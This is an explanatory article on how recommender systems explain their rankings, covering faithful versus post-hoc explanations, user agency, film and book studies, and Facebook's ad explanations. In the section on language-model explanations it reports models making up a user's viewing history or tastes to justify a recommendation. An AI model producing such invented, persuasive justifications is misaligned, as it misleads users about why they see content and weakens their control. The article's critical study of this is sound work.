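# Explaining rankings to users before or after the fact, and what it does to their control

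## What it means to explain a ranking, and when it can be done

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a particular user. Recommender systems rank the posts in a social media feed, the films on a streaming service's home screen, the products in an online shop and many of the advertisements around them. Ranking means sorting items by a score. The score differs from user to user, so two people who open the same app at the same time can see different items at the top.

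Companies have long offered reasons for how they rank things. In their survey *Explainable Recommendation*, Zhang and Chen (2018) mention shop labels such as "people also viewed", which were in use before academics took much interest in the subject. Some services now also let people inspect the interests the software has inferred about them, or try a different order before settling on it. Whether any of this gives users more say over what they see is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what kind of explanation they get and when.

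### How a feed gets its order

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the feed code that the social network X published in 2025 and found four stages. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others found by models of the user's interests. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will engage with each candidate. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already familiar to the user. Finally, the software mixes in advertisements and other modules.

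Facebook works in much the same way. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, says the system collects posts from friends, pages and groups, cuts them to about 500 with a lightweight model, makes its predictions and sorts the posts by a relevance score. Many of the inputs are implicit signals, which are behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as how often in the past seven days you scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts. Pressing "Show less" is an explicit signal, a deliberate instruction.

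Before sorting posts, the system combines its predictions about each one into a single score, a step that users never see. X says it calculates this score by multiplying the predicted probability of each action by a weight for that action, then adding the results. The weights strongly affect the ranking. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 blog post by S. Messing, who reported that one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author engaged with the reply. The 2025 release omits the weights that X uses in production. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the live code depends on something missing from the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Even someone who reads the source code therefore cannot work out why one post ranked above another.

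### A feed of three posts

Suppose a service scores the posts in a feed on three quantities, each between 0 and 1: predicted watching, whether the user follows the account, and recency.

Score = 0.8 × predicted watching + 0.1 × followed account + 0.1 × recency

| Post | Predicted watching | Followed account | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
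| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.57 |

The feed shows A, then C, then B, and the user wonders why A came first. A scored 0.77, with 0.72 from predicted watching and 0.05 from recency. If the prediction is based on her viewing history, the label "you watched similar videos" is a faithful explanation, meaning that it names the factors that actually produced the ranking.

The label "posted recently" would mislead her, though it isn't exactly false. Recency adds only 0.05 to A's score, and A is the oldest of the three posts, so it would have come last on recency alone. A user who believes the label will also change the wrong setting. If she is tired of videos like A and switches recency off, A falls to 0.72, C to 0.48 and B to 0.42, and the order stays the same.

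Both labels are post-hoc explanations: they appear after the software has ranked the item and put it on the screen. A proactive explanation comes before or during use, while the user can still affect the ranking. In this feed it might be a slider marked "accounts I follow", with a preview underneath. As she drags it, the weights shift from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the preview puts B in front with 0.74, ahead of A with 0.41 and C with 0.33. She learns what following an account is worth before she commits to anything, and she can still cancel. (Lawyers have a related pair of terms, ex ante and ex post.)

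For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about the recommenders they use and a mock-up with extra controls. One participant wanted an option for "adjusting interests before generating" the recommendations.

Explaining a ranking beforehand is not necessarily better, though. The preview shows how the weights affect these three posts, but not why the model gave A a 0.9 for watching. A reason attached to a post the user is looking at can be more concrete than any settings page. However, the ranking has already happened, so what she learns can only help her next time, and only if she can act on it.

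### The other meaning of "post-hoc"

Computer scientists also use "post-hoc" for a method in which a separate model generates an explanation for a finished output, while the workings of the model that produced the output stay hidden. Zhang and Chen compare this to people who decide first and look for a justification afterwards. They contrast it with model-intrinsic explanation, where the recommending model is transparent enough to supply the reason.

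An explanation can be post-hoc in timing without being post-hoc in method, as two food recommenders in *Evaluation of the User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders*, by Buzcu, Kuru and colleagues, show. The baseline filters recipes by the user's constraints, scores and sorts the rest, and picks the best. It then generates an explanation, in one version by building a decision tree from past acceptances and rejections and taking the three features that matter most in the tree. The other recommender uses a single model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), both to choose the recipe and to find the reason. Both systems give users the explanation after the choice, but only the baseline uses a separate method to produce it. Buzcu and colleagues warn that explanations from a separate model may not reflect the actual decision. The random forest's explanation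 may not either, because it gives the feature that carries most weight across the whole forest, which may not be the one that decided the choice of this recipe.

The reason a system gives for a recommendation can be very different from how it chose the item. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes point out in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* that a shop can mine its sales records for rules of the "Customers who bought ..." kind and use them to justify an item that a quite different algorithm selected. Language models have made such justifications easy to write. According to *From latent factors to language* (2025), most explanation methods built on language models are post-hoc in the technical sense.

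A separate model can still give the right reason, but somebody has to check that reason against the ranking, and a weak check shows little. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models, sensibly defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the rationale for the recommendation, but the automated part of its test compares the explanation's claims with the item's recorded properties. "Posted recently" could pass because post A does have a recent date, even if the date didn't affect its ranking. A stricter test is to change something and see whether the ranking changes. Buzcu and colleagues describe research of this kind, which looks for the smallest change in an item's features that would have kept it off the list.

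From here on "post-hoc" refers to timing, unless the method is at issue.

### One item or the whole system

The label under post A is an item-level explanation, which answers the question "Why am I seeing this post?" The scoring formula, or a plain-language account of it, is a system-level explanation, which answers "How does this feed work?" A system-level explanation is the same for everyone, and people can read it before they open the feed. From Meta's public description, which is of this kind, a Facebook user can learn that scrolling past a friend's posts affects the predictions, but not which of her own habits moved a cousin's photograph down her feed.

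A general account may be the less useful kind of explanation for someone who wants to change what she sees. Jannach and colleagues argue that users can do little with a description of the overall strategy, but that an explanation referring to their own inputs gives them something to correct. Their example is Amazon, which labelled products "Because you bought" and let customers say whether it should keep using that reasoning. Someone who had bought a present for a nephew could stop the shop from treating it as a sign of her own taste.

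Most explanations, at least in research, do not come with a control for the user. Jannach and colleagues report a review of more than 200 papers on explanations, of which only seven focused on letting users tell the system it was wrong.

Controls can also come without explanations. Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it. They give users real control, but users have to guess which posts the software will treat as similar. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) says control mechanisms are useless "if you do not know which knob to turn". *SteerEval* (2026), which covers recommenders that people can steer by editing a written profile, says users should ideally understand how best to make changes, and that steering should not take them too much effort.

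### Having control and feeling in control

User agency is the ability to form a view of what one wants to see and to bring it about. It takes both understanding and effective control, which is how much users' actions in fact change the ranking in the direction they intend. Understanding alone doesn't get people far. Fourteen of the 19 participants in the interviews by Wu and colleagues recognised that likes, blocks or searches could shape their recommendations, yet 12 felt they had limited control, and one remarked that understanding the logic of the algorithm "did not translate into feeling in control". (These were mostly students and people in technology or design, so the counts are no guide to the general public.)

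The participants were describing perceived control, which is how much influence users believe they have over the ranking. Their effective control can be greater or less than this. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviews 161 papers from 32 years of research on how people interact with computers. It separates material agency, a person's actual influence on an outcome, from experiential agency, the feeling of having that influence. Eighty of the papers dealt only with material agency, 46 only with experiential agency, and just 33 with both, so most of them could not have shown a mismatch between the two.

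People's sense of control does not always match the control they have. Bennett and colleagues cite experiments in which electrical stimulation moved people's muscles in response to an event before they could react themselves. When the researchers delayed the stimulation slightly, people felt more strongly that they had acted, even though the stimulation still came before their own reaction. A placebo control in a feed, which is a setting that does nothing or does something other than what it is labeled as doing, relies on the same mismatch.

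To find out about perceived control, researchers have to ask. Effective control they can sometimes calculate. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, call an item reachable if some permitted change to a user's own ratings would make the system recommend it. The share of unseen items that a user can reach is her "recourse". Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended the idea to systems that choose partly at random, and added two measures:

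- Rank gain is the number of places an item moves after the user acts.
- Lift is the highest chance of recommendation that the user can bring about for an item, divided by its chance if she does nothing.

In the three-post feed, the slider moves B from third place to first, a rank gain of two. To calculate lift, we can assume that the service draws its top post at random, with each post's chance proportional to e^(10 × score), which strongly favours high scores. B's chance is then about 6% at the original weights and 95% at the new ones. If the slider can't go beyond the new weights, the lift is about 17.

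Some items cannot be ranked first under any setting of the weights. Suppose a post D comes from an account the user does not follow, with 0.7 for predicted watching and 0.6 for recency. At the original weights it scores 0.62 and takes second place. No weights put it first, even though it beats C on watching and A on recency. The average of A and C is 0.75 for watching and 0.7 for recency, better than D on both counts, so at least one of them outscores D whenever either quantity has any weight. When neither has any, B leads. Dean and colleagues proved a similar result for matrix factorisation, a widely used technique that represents each item as a point in space. If the system recommends a single item at a time, only items at the outer corners of the set of points can be recommended, whatever ratings a user gives.

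These measures describe the best a user could do if she found the right action, which she may never do in a real feed. A faithful explanation could help her get closer to that result, and this is the main reason to think that explanation supports agency.

### Steering or reassurance

According to the steering hypothesis, people who know why an item appeared can tell when the system has misjudged them, pick the control that addresses the mistake and get a feed closer to what they want. The reassurance hypothesis predicts roughly the opposite. A plausible reason, true or not, makes the system seem sensible and open to inspection, so people relax and intervene less. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in general: if a language model gains people's trust through facile explanations today, they may ask it for fewer explanations later. People would then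 believe they have more control or understanding than they do.

Asking people whether they liked an explanation cannot show whether it improved their understanding, because they may like it either way. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at visualisations of how an AI system reached its decisions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanation raised their ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points and their trust by about 0.26. They may have understood more and trusted the system for that reason, or the fluent prose may only have made them feel that they understood more.

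A study of film recommendations shows how badly people's ratings of explanations can mislead. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had a language model write explanations from varying amounts of information and asked 216 people to rate them on six five-point scales. The highest average, 3.63, went to explanations written without the user's viewing history or any information about how the recommender worked, in which the model made up a taste to fit the film. The lowest, 3.12, went to explanations based on the path the recommender had actually followed from user to film. Length probably accounts for some of the gap, since raters preferred longer texts and the factual explanations were the shortest, at around 28 words. Participants were also judging recommendations meant for somebody else, and might have noticed if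 the model had invented a preference for them. Still, of the six statements they rated, they agreed most overall that the explanation would help them identify when the recommendations were wrong.

Behaviour is better evidence of whether explanations help people steer a ranking. If they do, people who get explanations should make corrections that move the ranking where they want it. People should make fewer corrections, while their ratings hold steady or rise, if explanations mainly reassure them. Counting clicks isn't enough, because someone whose feed already suits her has no reason to use the controls. Researchers also need to know what she wanted to see and whether she got it.

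## Reasons shown beside recommended films, books and papers

Early experiments on explanation usually began after a recommender had picked a film or a book. Researchers put a reason next to it, and users rated the item or the reason. The researchers rarely asked what users wanted to see or checked whether they got it. Such experiments can test whether a reason helps someone judge a recommendation or just makes her more willing to accept it, but they can't settle whether explanations help people steer a ranking.

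### Twenty-one ways to explain a film

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) reports a study using MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota. MovieLens used collaborative filtering, which predicts how much a user will like a film from the ratings of "neighbours", people with similar tastes. The researchers asked 78 users to imagine having a free evening and enough money for a cinema ticket. Each user saw 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see each film.

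The highest-scoring explanation, with an average of about 5.25, was a simple bar chart showing how many neighbours had given the film good, middling or bad ratings. Recommendations with no supporting data averaged about 4.5. Several explanations scored lower than that, including statistics on how closely the neighbours' tastes correlated with the user's.

The second-place explanation was a statement that MovieLens had been right about this user 80% of the time. It gave no information about the film or why the software picked it. It did well because the researchers were measuring willingness to go, and a good track record is a fair reason to go. In a further experiment, the researchers could not show that explanations helped people choose films they would actually like. Still, 86% of those who answered a survey said MovieLens should add explanations.

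The winning chart has a weakness too. Collaborative filtering recommends films that the neighbours rated highly, so the chart will nearly always look favourable and give people a reason to accept almost any film on the list.

### Persuading and informing

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, argued that researchers had been rewarding the wrong thing. An explanation can promote an item, meaning that it persuades the user to take it, or it can inform her, meaning that it helps her judge how much she will like it. Their test has three steps:

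1. The user sees the explanation without the item's title or author and rates the item from that alone.
2. She examines the item itself.
3. She rates it again.

If the first rating is higher than the second, the explanation oversold the item. If it is lower, the explanation undersold it.

In the following invented example, one reader rates four books out of 5, first based on each of three explanations and then after examining the books.

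| Book | Explanation P | Explanation Q | Explanation R | After examining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

P promotes the books, leaving her 1.5 points too optimistic on average. Q informs her fairly well, with no error above one point. Like Q, R has an average gap of zero, but only because its errors cancel out, and it doesn't help her tell a good book from a bad one. So the average gap must be small, and the first ratings must also rise and fall with the second.

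Bilgic and Mooney ran the real test with 34 people, mostly students, on LIBRA, a book recommender from UT Austin. They compared three styles of explanation:

- The neighbour style was the bar chart that had won on MovieLens.
- The keyword style listed words from the book's description that also featured in books the user had rated highly.
- The influence style listed the user's own past ratings that had done most to produce the recommendation. The software found them by removing each rating in turn and checking how much the new book's score changed.

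After examining the books, people rated them about 3.75 out of 5 on average. They had rated them about 4.5 from the neighbour chart alone, roughly three-quarters of a point too high. Ratings based on the keyword and influence styles were about the same, on average, as the later ratings. The keyword ratings had a correlation of about 0.3 with the later ratings, and the influence ratings had a slightly lower one. Ratings based on the neighbour chart did not correlate with the later ratings.

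So the most persuasive explanation in the first experiment was the least informative in the second. The sample was small, though, and participants read about each book instead of reading the book itself. Hiding the title also gave the explanation more weight than it would have in a shop, where customers can see the cover and the blurb. Still, the test can detect overselling that a satisfaction survey would miss, because a reader who has been oversold a book may be happy with the explanation at the time.

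The influence style is arguably the most faithful, since it comes from changing an input and recording how the score changes. Like Amazon's "Because you bought" label, it also shows users something they can correct.

### A reason from someone who doesn't know the reason

*User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* (2023) followed 39 people, most of them Chinese students, through a longer version of this procedure with films. They rated and reviewed 15 films they had seen, and an algorithm used the ratings to pick new films for them. Another 16 people, the "peers", then read each user's ratings and reviews and wrote what they would say to recommend the chosen films to that user.

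When the first group came back, they saw only a title and a picture, and said how much they wanted to watch the film and how much they expected to like it. They answered again after each explanation, and once more after reading the film's details. Some of the explanations were the peers' texts. The software had filled in the others from templates. Users rated the explanations out of 5:

| Explanation | "I understand why this movie is recommended" | Convincing | Satisfying |
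|---|---|---|---|
| Text by a peer | 3.59 | 3.70 | 3.79 |
| Share of similar users who liked the film | 3.60 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Similarity to a film the user had liked | 3.24 | 3.34 | 3.18 |
| Popularity | 3.23 | 3.22 | 3.24 |
| Attribute of the film, matched to the user | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.31 |
| Attribute of the film, picked at random | 2.80 | 2.81 | 2.95 |

The first column is odd because the peers had no access to the algorithm and could only guess why it had picked a film. Yet users felt they understood the recommendation as well from a peer's text as from the best of the templates. They had understood why somebody with their tastes might enjoy the film, which is reasonable to want to know, but not why the software ranked it highly.

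Explanations written by peers raised people's wish to watch a film from 3.24 to 3.70. They also brought people's expectations closer to their opinions after reading the details, so the explanations seem to have informed as well as persuaded, though nobody watched the films as part of the study. Attributes picked at random, or without regard to the user's tastes, put people off. Even attributes matched to those tastes could be weak reasons to watch. For example, one user read that *North by Northwest* was a film from the USA.

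The study also asked users why they did or didn't want to watch each film. Among the attribute explanations that satisfied them, 89.5% named something they had marked as a point in the film's favour, compared with 13.7% of those that left them dissatisfied. *User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* calls this "information accuracy", but it measures how well an explanation matches the user's reasons for watching. An explanation could score perfectly without naming any factor the recommender had used.

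A company that chooses its explanations by user satisfaction will gradually favour those that advertise the item well. These may suit someone looking for a film tonight, but they don't tell a person who wants to change her recommendations how to do so.

### When a language model writes the reason

Language models can write the kind of explanation a peer would write for every item on a list. In work on misleading explanations, Smets distinguishes two ways they can go wrong. An explanation may get a fact wrong, such as the director's name, or it may misrepresent how the system works, for instance by saying a film was recommended for its director when it was recommended for its popularity. Users can look up the first kind of mistake but can't check the second.

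*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) bears on whether fluent writing persuades people more than it helps them understand. The study compared three groups among 759 people in the United States, all of whom received film recommendations. One group got no explanation, another got a generic text by GPT-4 Turbo about the film's merits, and the third got a text of similar length that linked the film to others they had seen. Participants then rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 7.

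| Measure | No explanation | Generic text | Text citing viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, trust and ability to give feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

The fluent but generic text did not make people feel better informed, and it made them less willing to watch. The prose may have contributed, since it compared *Interstellar* to a "space burrito". Citing the viewing history raised all three scores, and it raised people's sense of understanding more than their willingness to watch. The group of ratings that includes understanding had the biggest gain, 0.44 points, while willingness to watch rose by 0.24.

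But these are ratings of understanding, and there are reasons to doubt them. People with no explanation still averaged 4.94 out of 7 on statements about whether "the text" helped them understand, trust or correct the recommendation. The model was given a film and told to highlight how it appealed to the user's viewing history, so it would have produced a connection whether or not that history had influenced the choice. The history recorded only what people had seen, not whether they had liked it, and Feng and colleagues warn that a text like this can attribute to users a taste they don't have. They did not ask people to rate the films again after learning more about them, which would have shown whether the extra willingness was justified.

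In the experiment by Wardatzky and colleagues, where invented reasons got the best ratings, two other language models also made up a viewing history or a favourite genre when they had no information about a user's tastes. When the researchers told the original model that the aim was to make the system more transparent, people rated its explanations as more transparent, even though some contained no true information about the system. Texts that were harder to read also got better ratings, apparently because people took density as a sign of substance.

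A company can give the language model real quantities from the recommender to explain. The recommender in *From latent factors to language* sorts users into explicit types and predicts scores on the same scale as people's own ratings, and a language model puts these into words. The 326 participants judged the explanations for transparency, effectiveness, persuasion, trust and satisfaction. These judgments were all opinions, and a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether an explanation came from the recommender's calculations.

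Presentation can change people's trust even when the information stays the same. In *Visual or Textual*, Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) showed 54 people identical information about recommended study materials, once as charts and coloured highlights and once in sentences. Trust and satisfaction were higher with the visual version, while perceived control and transparency were about the same. Perceived control here meant control over how much detail the explanations gave, which has little to do with control over the recommendations.

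### Explaining one paper or the whole feed

Very few of these studies test whether an explanation helps people correct a recommender. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, by Radensky, Downey and colleagues, came closer to testing this with Semantic Sanity, a system that builds feeds of computer-science papers. It scores papers with a linear model that gives each term in a paper a weight, so it can generate explanations directly from the weights.

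The item-level explanation listed two to four terms that had counted in favour of a paper. The system-level explanation was a sidebar listing the 80 terms that mattered most to the whole feed. Unlike Meta's public description, it described the model behind the user's own feed. In the first study, users could also raise or lower the weight of a term, as in the adjustable recommenders covered in a later section.

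The two purposes of the item-level list conflicted. The most accurate lists tended to repeat the same few terms from paper to paper, leaving users little to adjust. The designers therefore added some randomness, which made the lists somewhat less accurate but showed users a wider range of terms.

Thirty researchers took part in the first study. Half used the item-level and system-level explanations in separate sessions, and the other half had both together. They spent up to 15 minutes making a feed as relevant as they could. Those with both explanations were more confident that they could say how the system should change, but the differences were no longer statistically significant after Radensky and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Nine of the 30 said they had forgotten the item-level explanations or rarely used them, though the layout may have been partly responsible. The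 sidebar had some practical uses, such as helping one participant notice that the feed was favouring a particular author and turn that author down.

The second study, with another 30 researchers, tested participants instead of measuring their confidence. Participants judged which of six recommended papers were relevant to a feed's topic. They then ranked three more papers as they thought the system would rank them, which is a good check on whether someone understands a recommender. None of the explanations gave a significant advantage on either task. Computer scientists can often judge a paper by its title, so they may not have needed the help. Also, with groups this small, only a large difference would have shown up. Neither study had a group without explanations, so they can't show whether an explanation was better than none.

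One of the test feeds shows what a system-level explanation can add. It was supposed to cover misinformation on social media, but its model had drifted towards the coronavirus and was missing papers on other kinds of misinformation. Labels on recommended papers cannot easily reveal this, because the missing papers have no labels. The sidebar listed "covid" among the top terms. People who had only the sidebar finished the ranking task on this feed faster than people with both explanations, but a follow-up with time limits found no clear advantage for any of the explanations.

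### Who looks at the reason?

*User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, by Tran, Felfernig and colleagues, measured how many people look at an explanation when it is behind a button. Its 553 participants each received one recommendation, for a restaurant, a short tour or a place to live for a couple of years. After rating it, they could press a button such as "Why this restaurant?" Between 56% and 71% did, depending on the type of item and explanation. Overall, the type of item made no significant difference to how many looked, although the researchers had assumed it would affect people's need for explanations.

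The figures look more interesting when split by how much people liked the recommendation. These are the shares who opened the explanation:

| Rating of the item | Restaurant | Tour | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 44% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 53% | 50% | 79% |
| 3 | 58% | 46% | 45% |
| 4 | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 (highest) | 64% | 60% | 61% |

People who liked a suggested restaurant or tour were more likely to look at the explanation, but for accommodation, those who disliked the suggestion were the most likely to look. Tran and colleagues suggest that someone facing a big decision wants to know what went wrong, while someone choosing dinner moves on from a bad suggestion and checks only the promising ones.

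If that is right, it is a problem for the steering hypothesis. Feeds involve many small decisions, and the people with the most reason to correct a recommendation would be the least likely to read why it appeared. But the evidence is thin. None of the links between ratings and looking at explanations was statistically significant, and an earlier study of films by some of the same researchers found that people looked more when they were less satisfied, even though choosing a film is also a small decision. About 94% of the participants were students, and the restaurants, tours and flats came from data the researchers had made up.

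Even the lowest figure in the table, 42%, is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. The participants knew they were in a study and had only one recommendation to think about. Someone scrolling past hundreds of posts has much less reason to stop and ask about one of them.

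## Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Researchers can check Facebook's ad explanations because anyone can buy an ad. If they choose an ad's audience themselves, they know what the explanation should contain and can compare it with what Facebook shows the people who receive the ad. For most other systems, even researchers can't check an explanation against the ranking it is supposed to explain.

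Facebook has offered these explanations since 2014. A menu in the corner of each ad includes "Why am I seeing this ad?", which opens a short explanation. A separate page called Ad Preferences lists the interests and other attributes that Facebook has inferred about the user.

### How an ad reaches a user

In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, split the process into three steps:

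1. Facebook infers attributes for each user from what she likes, clicks and browses.
2. An advertiser describes the audience it wants by combining attributes, or uploads a list of its customers' contact details, and sets a bid.
3. When a user is about to see an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes her.

Ad Preferences covers what Facebook has inferred about a user, and the "Why am I seeing this ad?" button covers the audience the advertiser chose. In 2018, neither explained why one ad had beaten the others in the auction.

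The highest bid doesn't always win. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Meta, which owns Facebook, combines the bid with predictions of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants and how good she will find the ad. In the following invented example, three advertisers all target adults in Germany, and a simplified system ignores quality and multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click.

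| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | €1.00 | 1% | 1.0 cent |
| Running shoes | €0.50 | 4% | 2.0 cents |
| Holiday | €0.80 | 2% | 1.6 cents |

The user sees the shoe ad. Facebook could truthfully tell her that the shoe company wants to reach adults in Germany, but so do the bank and the travel agent. The shoe ad won because of the 4% prediction, which an explanation of the advertiser's choices leaves out.

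### Test campaigns with known audiences

Andreou and colleagues wrote a browser extension that collected ads and their explanations from 35 volunteers, recruited from co-workers and family. They then ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at these volunteers. The ads were harmless suggestions to take a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice, and the researchers bid about three times the recommended price to get them delivered. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, producing 254 explanations from 14 people. Although this group is small, a single counterexample is enough to show that an explanation can fail.

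Most explanations had two parts. One began "One reason you're seeing this ad is that" and named something the advertiser had asked for. The other began "There may be other reasons" and mentioned age, gender and location.

The researchers tested whether explanations were complete and whether they were correct. In their conference slides, Andreou and colleagues illustrate the difference with an advertiser who targets people interested in both koalas and kangaroos:

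| Reason given to the user | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The advertiser wants people interested in koalas and kangaroos | Complete |
| The advertiser wants people interested in koalas | Incomplete |
| The advertiser wants people interested in wallabies | Incorrect |
| The advertiser may want people interested in wallabies | Misleading |

Facebook's explanations were incomplete in all 79 experiments where researchers combined two or three targeting attributes. Every recipient had all of the attributes, but each explanation named only one.

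Leaving attributes out can be sensible, since a long list would overwhelm most people, but it matters which attribute the software keeps. When two attributes were of the same type, such as interests, it named the more common one in all 52 explanations. The explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) mentioned only video games. When the types differed, demographic attributes took precedence over interests, interests over customer lists, and customer lists over behaviour. Andreou and colleagues say their results suggest this rule but don't prove it.

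The most common attribute is usually the worst one to show someone who wants to know why she in particular got the ad. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, naming the first rules out only 10% of users, while naming the second rules out 99%. The rule also lets advertisers hide their targeting. An advertiser targeting a sensitive attribute can add a very common one, such as using a mobile device, and expect recipients to see that instead.

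Advertisers could also target people who lacked an attribute, but the explanations never mentioned this in three experiments that did so. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had already shown that advertisers could exclude people by race from housing ads. People excluded this way don't see the ad, so they can't use its "Why am I seeing this ad?" button.

The correctness test showed a different fault in 65 experiments where the researchers had set no location. Every explanation still said that the advertiser "may" want to reach people living in or near a particular place, which was always the recipient's own location. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading instead of incorrect because of the word "may". They suspected that Facebook's software added the location automatically, and did not think the company meant to deceive anyone.

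### How a true reason can mislead

Apart from the location, Facebook's explanations were true but incomplete. A user who asks why she is seeing an ad and gets one reason will reasonably assume it is an important one. She could hardly tell from the words "one reason" that it may be the least distinctive of several.

Suppose a lender targets people interested in both video games and debt relief. Facebook's explanation mentions only video games because they are the more popular interest, so the recipient concludes that the lender is targeting gamers and doesn't learn that Facebook has linked her with debt. If she removes "video games" from her profile, she drops out of this campaign, which requires both interests, but another lender can still reach her by targeting debt relief and football.

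A false reason might do less harm than a true but partial one, which gives the user nothing to object to. If the explanation cited an interest in wallabies that she didn't have, she would at least know that something was wrong.

Andreou and colleagues examined the texts of the explanations and left users' reactions for later work, so their study doesn't show how often people draw the wrong conclusion. They cite a 1978 experiment at a copying machine in which empty reasons gained people's trust almost as well as meaningful ones. That fits the reassurance hypothesis, though the setting was quite different from a Facebook feed.

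### The list of inferred interests

The researchers also copied each volunteer's Ad Preferences page every day for five months. Volunteers had between 4 and 893 attributes, with a median of 153, and 93% of the attributes were interests. On the average page, about 11 attributes appeared or disappeared each day. Facebook kept no history, so a user who checked the page after seeing an odd ad could find that the attribute behind it was gone.

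Facebook gave a reason for each interest, but 97% of these reasons were too vague to act on. Typically, Facebook told the user she had liked a page related to the interest but didn't name the page. To test whether the reasons were correct, the researchers set up a fake account and liked 22 pages about American politics and television shows. Facebook inferred 27 interests and attributed all of them to liked pages, which was consistent with the account's only activity. So the reasons may well have been true, but users couldn't tell from them which of their actions to undo or avoid.

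The list was also incomplete. Twenty-four volunteers received ads whose explanations cited attributes that had never appeared on their pages, 205 in all, although the daily copies could have missed some short-lived ones. The list included nothing from data brokers, companies that collect information such as income and purchases, even though they supplied 45% of the ready-made targeting attributes for the United States. The button named the broker but not the attribute the advertiser had chosen, such as a certain income.

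### Facebook's reply

Facebook told the news site Quartz that it had tested its explanations on users and found that they did not want too much detail. Matt Hural, a product manager, said people "prefer a few reasons" so that they can adjust their settings. The company said it was fixing the location error, and that its review process was meant to catch malicious advertisers before their ads appeared. It defended the word "may" by saying that its own algorithm, as well as the advertiser's choices, can cause someone to see an ad.

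The point about detail is fair, and Alan Mislove, who co-wrote the study, agreed that a very detailed explanation could overwhelm people. But keeping explanations short doesn't justify showing the most common attribute, since the rarest would take up no more room. The defence of "may" is even weaker, because the text said that the advertiser might want people in a certain place, which is a claim about the advertiser, not about Facebook's algorithm.

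By the time Quartz reported the reply, Facebook had stopped letting advertisers target people with data from brokers. The explanations had failed to cover this kind of targeting, so ending it removed the gap.

### When the advertiser no longer chooses

Since then, advertisers have handed more of the targeting to Meta. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how advertisers using Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools, supply an objective, a budget, a country and the material for the ad, and the system decides who sees it. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reports a further step in June 2026, with advertisers providing only context and guidance. Meta has also used people's AI chats to target ads since 16 December 2025, according to *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (Proton, 2025).

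This makes a complete explanation less useful. If an advertiser asks only for adults in Australia, "adults in Australia" describes its choices completely and correctly. That explanation would pass both 2018 tests, but the user would learn almost nothing from it.

Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, found many explanations like this. Two of them collected 180 ads from their own Facebook and Instagram feeds in January 2023. One was for a performing arts centre in Brisbane which, according to the explanation, wanted to reach people aged 18 and over in Australia. Meta is unlikely to have been showing the ad to adults all over the country. The user can't tell whether the advertiser had asked for a narrower audience that the explanation left out, or Meta's system had predicted who was likely to respond.

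The pattern held in a much larger collection, the Australian Ad Observatory, to which 1,817 people donated the ads they saw on Facebook. In 40% of nearly 790,000 ad sightings, Facebook's explanation listed only age or gender and location.

Burgess and colleagues found the button most informative when an advertiser had uploaded a customer list. One of them learned that a marketing agency had given Facebook their phone number on behalf of a local business. But even a perfect explanation of one ad to one person couldn't show who else did or didn't receive it, or whether someone who gambles a lot is getting more and more betting ads. Answering those questions takes data from many users over time.

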